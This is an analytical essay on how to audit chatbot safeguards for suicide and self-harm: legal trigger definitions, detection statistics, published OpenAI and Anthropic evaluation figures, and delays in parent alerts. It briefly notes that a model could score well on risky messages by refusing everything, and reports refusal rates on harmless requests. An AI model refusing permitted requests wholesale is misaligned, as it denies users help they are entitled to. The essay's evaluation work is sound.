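California's SB 243 defines neither "evidence-based methods" nor "suicidal ideation." In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), Hanson argues that operators can't tell what would satisfy such laws. FPF knows of no accurate, validated method for predicting at scale, outside clinical settings, whether someone intends self-harm or suicide.

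FPF is probably right about prediction, which is hard even for specialists. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four would die by suicide in the next couple of years. But the laws mostly require operators to recognise that a user has expressed suicidal thoughts, which is easier, and researchers can test this by comparing a classifier's decisions with clinicians' labels. Hanson's complaint about undefined terms is harder to answer. A classifier might match clinicians closely on stated plans and poorly on a wish to be dead, and SB 243 doesn't establish whether such a wish counts.

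The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), whose chatbot rules take effect on 1 January 2027, requires operators to detect risk with evidence-based methods. It also requires them to follow "clinical best practices and expertise" when they refer a user who has already received a referral and expresses risk again. Hanson presents the second standard as an alternative to the first that may add to the confusion, but the two apply to different tasks. A clinician could judge whether showing the same hotline number a second time is good practice without knowing anything about the classifier, so the second standard can't replace the first.

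Connecticut's trigger is an expression "clearly indicating a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence". The word "clearly" would let an operator exclude the girl's message. But Connecticut requires operators to post the protocol itself, while California requires only "details", so Connecticut residents may see more of the definitions.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) covers "suicidal ideation or intent or self-harm ideation or intent". Hanson argues that detecting intent means inferring a user's state of mind, which privacy laws in states such as Washington restrict. But some users state their intent outright, and on the Columbia scale intent is the more serious end of ideation. Oregon's inclusion of thoughts of self-harm without any wish to die is probably a larger addition than its inclusion of intent. A deployer needs a separate category for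 these thoughts and needs to define it carefully, because Connecticut's definition of "self-harm" includes injuries with suicidal intent and Byun and colleagues' does not.

A California bill came closer to a testable trigger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), a staff analysis, describes a "credible crisis expression" as a statement that reasonably indicates intent or desire to harm oneself or others, judged from context and not from keywords alone. The first such statement would lead to a warning and a crisis referral. After a second within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop responding until a person had reviewed the case. People could disagree about which statements "reasonably indicate" intent or desire, but a tester could check whether the chatbot follows this sequence and applies the 72-hour window. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), the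 bill's final committee hearing was cancelled at its author's request in June 2026.

Under Adam's Law, which passed, the stronger response depends on whether the operator "determines" that a threat is credible and imminent. An operator with a narrow definition will find fewer threats and so have fewer duties. Regulators could limit this by treating a method as evidence-based only if the operator has defined each trigger and tested its classifier against labels from clinicians applying the same definition.

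### OpenAI's categories and GoGuardian's

OpenAI groups sensitive conversations into three areas: severe symptoms such as psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It says its taxonomies are detailed guides to these conversations and to good and bad replies, but its announcement doesn't include them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* gives a little more detail by listing test results for self-harm "intent" and self-harm "instructions" separately.

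GoGuardian's five categories for suicide and self-harm all fall under the second of OpenAI's three headings. OpenAI uses its taxonomies to train and assess the model's replies, while GoGuardian's categories determine which adults receive an alert. GoGuardian gives "I want to die" as an example of ideation without active planning, so a tester can predict that the phrase on its own should not go to the night reviewers. A tester could not predict from OpenAI's headings which phrases should trigger ChatGPT's alerts to parents.

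OpenAI's list is broader than GoGuardian's. GoGuardian's *About Beacon* describes software that looks for suicide risk, self-harm and possible harm to others, but doesn't mention delusions or a pupil's growing dependence on a chatbot. A district that relied on GoGuardian's categories would need another way to notice those problems.

### Whether published triggers help users avoid them

Publishing triggers could help users evade detection, which is a serious concern because those users would also miss the help that detection is meant to bring. Saltz and Leibowicz report that many people already avoid disclosing suicidal thoughts to human helpers because they fear involuntary hospitalisation.

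But these people fear the consequence, and they didn't need a published taxonomy to guess at it. Some might write more openly if they knew that expressing a wish to be dead leads to a list of helplines, not a visit from the police, though others would write less. A deployer could measure the effect by comparing what reviewers see in the months before and after it publishes its definitions.

The Columbia scale is some evidence that openness can work. Anyone can read its questions and see which answers lead to safety precautions, and clinics use it anyway. The comparison with AI products is imperfect, since a clinician can also notice a patient's manner and ask again.

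Definitions are also less useful for evading detection than phrases or thresholds. If a classifier judges meaning, knowing that it looks for suicidal thoughts does little to help a user discuss them undetected. A deployer could therefore publish its categories, definitions, responses and a few clear examples, and give the thresholds, test messages and closest borderline cases only to auditors.

Under this arrangement, a company could publish a broad definition but set the threshold so high that only the most explicit messages trigger a response. The auditor should therefore say publicly whether the product's flags match the published definition at each severity level, which it can do without revealing the threshold. Someone other than the company should hold the test messages, or the company could tune its product to them. Saltz and Leibowicz report that participants at a March 2026 workshop,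 including staff from AI companies, broadly agreed that it is not enough for companies to measure their systems against their own rubrics. Participants also wanted a trusted third party to hold sensitive conversation data for researchers.

Exclusion rules are the hardest part to publish because parents most need to know which kinds of message never lead to an alert, but the same information would help a teenager avoid one. If an exclusion is broad enough to be worth exploiting, the deployer would do better to narrow it than to keep it secret, for instance by showing helplines to people who write fiction about suicide, as Anthropic does.

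## Detection rates: how often the system catches real cases

Once a deployer has defined what counts as a case, an auditor can ask how many cases the system catches. That number alone isn't enough, because a system that flagged every conversation would catch every user in danger but overwhelm its reviewers. An auditor needs at least the first two of these figures, and a school or hospital that has to act on the flags will care most about the last.

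- Sensitivity = real cases flagged ÷ all real cases
- Specificity = harmless cases left unflagged ÷ all harmless cases
- Positive predictive value = real cases flagged ÷ everything flagged

Engineers often call sensitivity "recall" and positive predictive value "precision".

### A million conversations

Suppose a chatbot holds a million conversations in a month, and the user is in real danger in 1,500 of them (0.15%). Its classifier for detecting these cases has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%.

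| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real cases | 1,425 | 75 | 1,500 |
| Harmless conversations | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| Total | 11,410 | 988,590 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,425 of the 11,410 flags mark real cases, so the positive predictive value is about 12%. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, but there are 666 harmless conversations for every real case. If specificity rose to 99.9%, about 1,000 flags would be false and 59% of all flags would mark real cases. At five minutes per flag, reviewers would need about 200 hours a month instead of 950.

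Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging how well a classifier detects rare events. The first classifier is right about 99% of conversations, so a deployer could call it "99% accurate", but a classifier that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.85% of them.

The positive predictive value also depends on who uses the product. In a mental health app where 3% of conversations were real cases, about 75% of the flags raised by the classifier in the table would be correct. The figure from Lawrence, Kansas, a little over a third, reflects how often pupils there were in danger as well as how good the software was, so another district shouldn't expect the same result.

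### Why misses are hard to find

An auditor can estimate the positive predictive value by reading a few hundred randomly chosen flags. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because the 75 missed cases are among 988,590 unflagged conversations. A random sample of 10,000 of these would contain 0.76 missed cases on average, and nearly half of such samples would contain none.

A sample with no failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This gives the rule of three: after n tests with no failures, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. (The estimate of 300,000 summaries for Pieces came from the same arithmetic.) If the auditor finds no misses in 10,000 unflagged conversations, the limit is 0.03%, or about 300 missed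 cases in the whole month. The classifier caught 1,425, so its sensitivity could be as low as 83%. If the auditor found one miss, that figure would fall to about 75%.

The auditor would have to read about 130,000 conversations to find ten misses on average. At two minutes each, this would take more than 4,000 hours, and the auditor would be reading the private conversations of people who were almost all in no danger.

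Small failure rates still matter for the largest products. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, as OpenAI estimated a few months earlier, that would be 1.35 million people. A classifier with a sensitivity of 95% would miss 67,500 of them each week. As Hanson points out, missed cases also reduce the accuracy of the referral reports that state laws require.

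### Reading the conversations most likely to contain misses

Many classifiers give each conversation a score and flag those above a threshold. Misses are probably most common just below the threshold, so an auditor can read more conversations from that range. Suppose 60 of the 75 misses are among the 50,000 unflagged conversations with the highest scores. An auditor who read 5,000 of these and 5,000 of the rest would expect to find about six misses. Each miss found in the high-scoring group represents ten, because the auditor read a tenth of that group. If the auditor found six there and none in the rest, the estimate would be 60 misses and a sensitivity of 96%.

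The estimate's weakness is the other group, which has almost 940,000 conversations. Finding no misses in a sample of 5,000 is compatible with up to about 560 misses in the whole group, so sensitivity could be as low as 70%. If the classifier completely fails to detect some kind of message, conversations containing it will be in this group. An auditor should therefore publish the lower limit for sensitivity along with the estimate.

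A second AI model can also help choose which conversations to read. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) searched for missed cases in 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The team randomly selected conversations whose users had agreed to the use of their data, half from September 2025 and half from December. A language model checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the model had flagged but Ash's classifier had not.

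The psychologists found 80 real cases that the classifier had missed. In 77 of them, the chat model still gave the user crisis resources in its reply, which is good evidence for having two separate safeguards. The other three users had mentioned self-harm but got no crisis resources in that conversation.

Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. But the psychologists decided that 264 of those conversations contained no risk. If the remaining 536 were all real cases, the failure rate was 0.56%, and the classifier on its own caught 456 of them, or 85%. These figures are rough because the psychologists didn't check the 456. They also didn't read a sample of the conversations that the judge left unflagged, and Stamatis and colleagues accept that their estimate is a lower bound on failures.

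The paper also gives the failure rate as 3 in 20,000, or 0.015%. Most of those 20,000 conversations were harmless, so even a system that missed all 536 cases would have a failure rate of only 2.7% by this measure.

The psychologists read September conversations that the judge had flagged in at least one of its four checks, and 45 of 276 were real cases. For December, they read only conversations with at least three flags, and 35 of 68 were real cases. The stricter rule saved a lot of reading, but nobody looked at the December conversations with one or two flags, so the absence of failures that month is weaker evidence than it appears.

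The paper describes the three failures as edge cases. In one, the user's last message was only an ambiguous abbreviation. In the other two, Ash gave support but no hotline, though in one of these it persuaded the user to contact another person. Clinicians might reasonably think Ash handled those two well, but if a protocol promises crisis resources, an auditor should count all three as failures and explain the circumstances separately.

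### Seeded tests and known incidents

In a seeded test, the tester doesn't have to search for missed cases because she knows how many dangerous conversations she sent. If the system flags all of 60 scripted cases, the rule of three puts the miss rate below about 5%. She would need 300 cases without a miss to support a claim of 99% sensitivity. The 40 scripted messages suggested earlier for checking a log would support a claim of only about 92%, even if the system flagged them all.

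The rule assumes that the tests are independent, and repeated runs of one script aren't. Stamatis and colleagues also ran published sets of test prompts on several models. On a set about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replied safely in all 2,000 runs, which consisted of 20 prompts repeated 100 times each. For a new prompt of a similar kind, 3/20, or 15%, is a more sensible upper limit on the failure rate than the 0.15% that the rule gives for 2,000 independent tests. On ten different prompts about suicide and self-harm, from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, the same model gave harmful replies in 29% of 1,000 runs.

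A tester can make scripts more realistic by basing them on real conversations, with the users' consent, and by including indirect remarks like the 15-year-old's in the opening example. The measured sensitivity still applies only to those scripts.

The third method starts from known cases of harm. Suppose a school district learns that nine pupils who used its monitored accounts went to hospital after a suicidal crisis last year. Its records show that the software had flagged six of them beforehand. That is a sensitivity of 67%, but with so few pupils the 95% interval runs from about 30% to 93%. Several districts would have to combine their figures to get a useful estimate.

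This comparison can understate how well the software works. If an alert got a pupil help in time, that pupil may never have gone to hospital, so some of the system's successes are missing from the list. Some pupils on the list may have written nothing on a school account that software could have detected. Companion services have no equivalent of the hospital records that researchers used to test Epic's sepsis model, so they would need families, hospitals or coroners to tell them what happened to their users.

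### OpenAI's figures

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages fall into a broader category that includes suicidal thoughts. These estimates of how common the problem is do not show how many cases the system misses.

OpenAI's estimates also depend on how accurately it detects real cases. If only 0.05% of users were real cases, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would still flag about 0.15% of users, and most of those flags would be false. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected for such errors. In a footnote, it says it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, but it doesn't give that share. Publishing that figure would have made the estimates much more useful.

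OpenAI also reports that the updated GPT-5 complied with the company's desired behaviour in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, compared with 77% for the previous version. An automated system graded the replies. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. The 9% failure rate in press reports, described in the section on companion chatbots, probably refers to the remaining conversations in this test. If so, it came from deliberately hard tests and covers more than failures to mention a helpline.

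Clinicians also reviewed 630 replies about self-harm and suicide, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from an older model, GPT-4o. For real traffic, OpenAI estimated a 65% reduction in replies that didn't fully comply. Neither figure comes with a starting rate, so the 65% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, and a hospital would judge those two products very differently.

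OpenAI's next system card, a developer's report on a model's tests, was for GPT-5.1 and scored self-harm intent separately from requests for self-harm instructions. It compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on OpenAI's regular set of hard conversations. Both versions scored 0.893 on self-harm intent, but the score on requests for instructions rose from 0.858 to 0.943. A single self-harm score would not have shown that the improvement on this set was in refusing to give instructions.

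OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) again gives only relative gains. Safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations, and by 39% when the signs of risk were spread over several conversations. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card published in August, gives absolute scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.934 on hard self-harm conversations. In longer conversations with simulated users, it scored 0.901, a statistically significant drop from 0.967 for the model it replaced. OpenAI disclosed the drop, but said it had seen no increase in bad replies in online experiments and would investigate the difference. Simulations and real traffic can evidently give different results on whether a product has got worse, so an auditor should ask for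 both.

The 0.901 score is the share of the chatbot's messages that had no failure. If failures were independent, about 35% of conversations with ten replies would have none. Failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make the true share higher, but nobody can calculate it from the score. OpenAI could easily publish the share of conversations with at least one failure.

The August card also includes OpenAI's first separate results for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm for this group, higher than its 0.934 on the general set. The two scores come from different test cases and standards, so they don't show that teenagers are safer than adults. The following month, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories for under-18s, including self-harm. OpenAI repeats in that card that its scores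 don't represent ordinary use and that readers should generally not compare them with those in earlier cards.

### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic published its first detailed results in December 2025. Given a single message involving clear risk, its three newest models responded appropriately 98.6% to 99.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless requests on the same subject. This refusal rate matters because a model could score well on risky messages by refusing everything. In conversations of several turns, the rate of appropriate responses was much lower, at 86%.

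Anthropic also had its models take over partway through real conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. Older models had sometimes handled these conversations badly, and the test measured whether a newer model could recover. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 did so 73% of the time. Users who press a feedback button are not a random sample, and Anthropic says the test doesn't measure how Claude behaves from the start of a conversation.

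The system card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, is more informative because it reports results both with and without the consumer application's system prompt. In multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately in 94% (± 7 points) with the prompt and 60% (± 14) without it. A school that buys a tutor built on this model shouldn't rely on the 94%, because the supplier may have written a much weaker prompt. Anthropic encourages developers to add comparable safeguards.

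For these tests, Anthropic's policy experts described each simulated user's character, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages. A conversation passed only if the model behaved appropriately throughout, so the 94% can't be compared with OpenAI's scores for individual messages. The card doesn't give the number of conversations, but if its margins of error are ordinary 95% intervals, there were only about 50. The earlier Claude Fable 5 scored 100% in the application, but by the rule of three, its true failure rate could still be as high as 6% if it was tested on 50 conversations. The results are too imprecise to show that Fable 5.1 is worse.

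None of these results measures how often Anthropic's classifier displays the crisis banner when it should. The same card does report recall, the share of harmful examples flagged, for the classifiers that block harmful cybersecurity requests. Anthropic could publish the equivalent figure for the banner, which would be more useful to an auditor of its safety protocol than another score for Claude's replies.

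### How the published rates compare

The table includes the main results from both companies and, for comparison, the Ash study.

| Published rate | Denominator | Who labelled or graded the cases | Chosen to be hard? | Could an outsider repeat it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 2025: 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent | ChatGPT's weekly users | OpenAI's detection system | No: real traffic | No |
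| OpenAI, 2025: 91% compliant | More than 1,000 test conversations | An automated grader | Yes | No: OpenAI holds the test set |
| OpenAI, 2025: 52% fewer undesired answers | 630 replies | Clinicians | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, 2026: 0.901 on self-harm | The chatbot's messages in simulated conversations | Not stated | Yes | No: OpenAI holds the scenarios |
| Anthropic, 2025: 91% appropriate | Real conversations shared by users; number not stated | Not stated | Yes | No |
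| Anthropic, 2026: 94% appropriate | Simulated conversations, probably about 50 | Graded with a rubric; grader not stated | Partly: users with planned tactics | Only with the scenarios and rubric |
| Stamatis and colleagues, 2026: 0.38% without crisis resources | 800 conversations flagged by an AI judge | Two psychologists, with a third for disagreements | No: random sample of consenting users | Only with Slingshot AI's records |

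Outsiders can't repeat most of these measurements, but they can make new ones. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research lab, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave it special access to study how the models offered to developers differ from the chatbot apps. OpenAI and Anthropic also shared anonymised information about how real users seek mental health support, which made the simulations more realistic. This cooperation is a good precedent for giving auditors access.

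A company that keeps its test set private could still let an independent auditor rerun the test and publish the number of cases.

### What should accompany a published rate

A reader needs the counts behind a percentage, the denominator, how the company chose the cases, who labelled them and how, the uncertainty, and separate results by age group and language. All of this fits in a paragraph. An invented example might read:

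> Between 1 July and 30 September 2026, version 4.2 of our app flagged 352 of 400 test conversations (88%, with a 95% interval of 84% to 91%). An independent clinic wrote the conversations to represent levels 1 to 3 of our published taxonomy and sent them from ordinary accounts. Two other clinicians labelled them without seeing our results. They agreed on 368, and a third clinician settled the other 32. The app flagged 276 of 300 conversations in English and 76 of 100 in Spanish. It flagged 126 of 150 written as users under 18, and 226 of 250 written as adults. The clinicians also read 500 randomly chosen flags from real conversations and confirmed 210 (42%, interval 38% to 46%).

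The overall detection rate is 88%, but it is 92% in English and 76% in Spanish. A district with many Spanish-speaking pupils would want to know this before buying the product. Anthropic tests single messages in seven languages but combines the languages in its suicide and self-harm results, so readers can't tell whether the model does worse in Hindi than in English.

The counts let readers check the uncertainty. The interval for Spanish is about 67% to 83%, which is wide but still below the English result. If the company had tested only 20 conversations in Portuguese and the app had flagged them all, readers could work out from a published "20 of 20" that the app might still miss up to about 15% of similar cases.

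Readers would still learn little from the example about real users whom the app missed. A deployer that has searched for such users should publish the results separately, including how many unflagged conversations human reviewers read, how those conversations were chosen, and the lowest sensitivity consistent with the findings.

Reporting results separately for each language requires more testing. To estimate a sensitivity of about 88% to within five percentage points, a company needs roughly 160 test conversations per language, or 1,600 for ten languages. Software can send that many in a day. Most of the cost is paying clinicians who speak each language to write and label the cases, which is another reason for deployers to share a test set.

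## Latency: how long the response takes

Even when a classifier catches a real case, the response can come too late. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage, "Treat us like adults"* quotes a letter in which experts note that the most acute suicidal crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours. An alert that takes six hours uses up an eighth to a quarter of that time.

### The stages of one response

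An auditor can divide the response to the 15-year-old in the opening example into five stages, each with its own start and end.

| Stage | Starts | Ends | Time taken | Who can measure it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message to flag | 23:40:00, she sends the message | 23:40:02, the classifier flags it | 2 seconds | The deployer |
| Flag to on-screen referral | 23:40:02 | 23:40:04, the banner appears | 2 seconds | The deployer; a tester can time the first two stages together |
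| Flag to human review | 23:40:02 | 00:05, a reviewer opens the case | 25 minutes | The deployer |
| Review to alert | 00:05 | 00:25, a text reaches her mother's phone | 20 minutes | The deployer and the phone company; a tester with a linked parent account can time the whole journey |
| Alert to a person acting | 00:25 | 06:30, her mother reads it and goes to her room | 6 hours 5 minutes | Her mother |

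When a deployer promises to alert parents "within an hour", the hour could start when the message is sent, when it is flagged or when the reviewer makes a decision. If the classifier had read conversations only once every six hours, it might have flagged the girl's message at 05:00, and her parents might have received the text at 05:45. The deployer would have kept a promise to alert them within an hour of detection, even though she had written the message six hours earlier.

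Measuring latency from the flag also favours a classifier that is slow to recognise danger. If the girl had written worrying messages on three evenings and the classifier flagged only the last, the measurement would leave out the first two evenings. The fairest starting point is the first message that meets the deployer's published definition of a trigger.

The end of the period matters just as much, because a text to an old phone number counts as sent within seconds even though nobody will ever read it. A deployer could ask the parent to tap a button to confirm they have seen the alert, and telephone or try a second contact if nobody confirms within ten minutes. In the girl's case, this would have helped far more than a faster review. If the reviewer had opened the case after 5 minutes instead of 25, the text would have arrived at 00:05, and her mother would still have been asleep.

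On-screen referrals are rarely too slow, but some never appear. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, found that in mental health tests ChatGPT gave no referral in over a quarter of the cases that called for one.

### Medians, percentiles and alerts that never arrive

An average can hide very slow responses. GoGuardian's figure for its reviewers, less than three and a half minutes, is an average. If 99 of 100 cases took one minute and the other took four hours, the average would be 3.4 minutes.

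The median is the time within which half the alerts arrive, so it doesn't show how much longer the slower half take. The 95th percentile, the time within which 95% arrive, is better for finding long delays. But if a company calculates both figures only from alerts that arrived, they leave out parents who should have received an alert but never did.

| | Product A | Product B |
| --- | --- | --- |
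| Alert within 10 minutes | 120 | 20 |
| Alert after 10 to 60 minutes | 30 | 170 |
| Alert after more than an hour | 10 | 8 |
| No alert | 40 | 2 |
| Median for alerts that arrived | 6 minutes | 35 minutes |
| 95th percentile for alerts that arrived | 3 hours | 58 minutes |
| Share of all cases with an alert within an hour | 75% | 95% |

By median, product A is almost six times as fast as product B, but it leaves 40 families without an alert, compared with 2 for B. A school might still prefer A for emergencies in which minutes matter, because it reaches 120 families within ten minutes and B reaches only 20. To weigh this up, the school needs the median, the 95th percentile and the share of alerts that never arrived.

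The company also has to choose a cut-off, such as 24 hours, after which it counts an alert as undelivered. Its records should show how often reviewers decided not to send an alert and how often a text failed to deliver. They won't include messages the classifier missed, so a company that calculates its undelivered share from flagged cases alone will understate it.

### What OpenAI has promised about timing

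OpenAI has offered alerts to parents since September 2025. *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), the Swedish page of OpenAI's launch announcement, describes the human review and the ways the company contacts parents but gives no time limit. MindSite News' *OpenAI launches parental safety controls for ChatGPT after a teen's death* reported that parents could expect the alerts hours after the system flagged a conversation.

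In May 2026 OpenAI launched alerts to contacts chosen by adult users and aimed to review the alerts in under an hour. This was the first numerical target for response time, but it applied to a different group of users and covered only the review.

ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and protections for users aged 13 to 17, followed in August. Torney and Radesky pointed out in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that nobody outside OpenAI knew how long alerts took to reach parents or how often the system failed to send one. Torney, who directs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, later told Dupré that parents would take the announcements to mean "this chatbot will tell you if your kid is in trouble" (Dupré, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, 2026).

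OpenAI made its firmest promise in October, in reply to criticism. A representative said that once a parent's and a teenager's accounts are linked, the company sends an alert "if there is perceived risk" and has "committed to send those in less than 1 hour" (Tech Times UK, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts*, 2026).

"Committed" is stronger than "strive", the word OpenAI used for the adult alerts, and sending an alert comes after reviewing it. But the time is measured from "perceived risk", which could mean the moment when the classifier flags a message or the moment when a reviewer agrees that the danger is real. If a case waited three hours for a reviewer, who then sent the alert in five minutes, OpenAI would have kept its promise only on the second reading.

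In late November, OpenAI's help page on the alerts did not mention the one-hour commitment. The page does warn that, after linking, "it may take up to a few hours before safety notifications can be sent". The representative had said that this delay occurs before the link is complete, while OpenAI checks the parent's identity. If the page is right, a parent could see that the accounts are linked and wrongly assume that the alerts are working. OpenAI could remove the doubt by showing when the alerts became active.

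### Two tests of ChatGPT's alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to parents. Testers wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, and no parent account received an alert. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes sessions of 15, 30 and 60 minutes.

In a separate set of 450 prompts, the testers received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of the prompts warranted a crisis resource. A message can call for a helpline without justifying a text to a parent, and one alert may reasonably cover several messages, so the difference of 249 is not a count of alerts OpenAI failed to send. However, the testers received no follow-up to either alert as the sensitive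 conversations continued, so a parent who missed the first alert would not have received another.

The Youth AI Safety Institute received alerts only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. It concluded that alerts probably depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a teenager's messages are.

OpenAI objected that much of the testing took place before it had fully launched its family controls. That could explain some missing alerts about disordered eating, because OpenAI added those in August 2026, but by then it had been sending alerts about self-harm for almost a year. The delay after linking accounts better explains some of the failures. However, Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours, according to Tech Times UK.

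The Center for Countering Digital Harm, an advocacy group known until 2026 as the Center for Countering Digital Hate, ran a smaller test from 13 to 16 October. Researchers set up one teenage account each for the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Canada, and linked each to a parent account at least a day before testing. They asked the same 30 questions from every account, ten of them about suicide and self-harm, starting a new conversation for each one.

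In *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, Brinsa reports that the British and Irish parent accounts received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The researchers checked the American and Canadian accounts for at least five days after the test and found no alerts. The Irish account later received a second alert, with a warning that OpenAI would temporarily pause the teenager's account. No parent received an alert about eating disorders, which the researchers also tested.

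OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the researchers' method isn't applied consistently across AI products. That is a fair complaint about a ranking of chatbots, but it has little bearing on whether ChatGPT's own alerts arrived.

The alerts on the two accounts that worked arrived well within OpenAI's one-hour limit, so a company that measured only delivered alerts could report that 100% were on time. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) gives the Center's much harsher summary, that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases. This is true if every question about suicide or self-harm should have led to its own alert, since the first round had 40 such questions and the whole test produced only three alerts. But a family mainly needs one timely alert, and by that standard the system worked for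 half the parents.

With alerts delivered for only two of four accounts, the 95% interval for the delivery rate runs from roughly 7% to 93%, so the test can't distinguish a system that nearly always fails from one that nearly always works. The test also doesn't show that alerts work better in Europe. If OpenAI's system had alerted two of the four accounts at random, both would have been in the same region, Europe or North America, one time in three.

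Tests on four accounts can still show that the system can alert a parent within 15 minutes, and that a parent can receive no alert after a child asks several questions about suicide. They can't show why the other two accounts produced no alert. The classifier may not have flagged the questions, or a reviewer may have decided that a question was not a sign of danger. The protocol would allow that decision by a reviewer, because OpenAI promises alerts about serious concerns, not about every mention of suicide.

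The Center's results also cast doubt on the institute's theory about account history. The Center's accounts had been linked for only about a day when testing began, yet two of them produced alerts quickly. If the institute used 13 accounts, and all 17 accounts in the two tests were equally likely to produce an alert, the two that did would both be among the Center's four only about 4% of the time. Something probably differed between the tests, such as the wording of the messages, the time since linking or a change OpenAI made in between. OpenAI could settle the question by stating whether account history affects alerts.

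### How many tests would be enough

Suppose OpenAI claimed publicly that at least 95% of the alerts it should send reach parents within an hour. If the true rate were exactly 95%, the chance that 59 independent tests would all succeed is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. A tester who sees all 59 succeed can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is at least 95%. Fifty-eight tests would be too few, because the chance would be 5.1%, which is above the 5% limit.

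Allowing one late or missing alert would raise the required number of tests to 93, and allowing two would raise it to 124. The tester has to choose the number in advance, because adding tests after a failure until the result looks good would make the confidence figure meaningless. A system that delivers 99% of alerts on time would have only a 55% chance of passing 59 tests in a row, so a larger test that permits one or two failures is fairer to the company.

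The tests need to be independent, so a tester would want at least 59 linked pairs of accounts rather than 59 messages from one account, with the messages spread over nights, weekends and holidays. If account history might matter, some pairs should be new and others should have weeks of ordinary use. Every test message should clearly meet the published criteria for an alert, or the company can reasonably reply that no alert was due. Accounts with invented teenagers may also breach the company's terms of service, so testers need legal protection.

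A test like this would take reviewers about five hours if each case took five minutes. That is a small amount of work for a large company, but a test case on a busy night could delay a real one. Spreading the tests over several weeks would reduce that risk and make it harder for the company to recognise them.

Seeded tests measure the total time from message to alert. An auditor needs the company's time stamps to find out which stage is slow, and these also cover far more cases than any tester could send.

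### Response times in schools

School suppliers advertise shorter times than OpenAI, but the figures cover different parts of the process.

| Claim or test | Starts | Ends | Kind of figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaggle: "around 15 minutes" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| GoGuardian: under 3.5 minutes | A reviewer receives the alert | The reviewer begins contacting the district | Average from 2020 |
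| Alongside and Sonar: within 15 minutes | The test user's message | A trained person is on the phone with a guardian | Outside test, number of cases not stated |
| OpenAI's parent alerts: under an hour | "Perceived risk" | OpenAI sends the alert | Commitment, with no results |
| The Center's test of ChatGPT: within 15 minutes | The first questions about suicide and self-harm | The alert arrives | Two of four accounts |

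GoGuardian reports the shortest time, but Alongside and Sonar have the most impressive result because they had a responsible adult on the phone within 15 minutes. None of the suppliers reports a 95th-percentile time.

A school district is in a better position than a parent to get a response-time commitment. It can write into its contract when timing starts and ends and what percentage of responses must meet the limit, and it can use GoGuardian's dashboard to work out how often reviewers failed to reach anyone. English schools can do the same when they agree a timescale for high-risk alerts with a supplier. They should set separate limits for term time and holidays, when the safeguarding lead may be abroad and unreachable.

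### Why laws avoid numbers

Legislators have mostly used general terms instead of specific time limits. Adam's Law in California requires "timely" support and requires operators that alert parents to do so "as soon as practicable", after legislators dropped a 12-hour limit.

An advantage of this wording is that a company that could alert a parent in ten minutes would have to do so, whereas a 12-hour limit would let it legally wait until the next morning. A fixed limit may also be too strict for a complicated case and too lenient for an obvious one.

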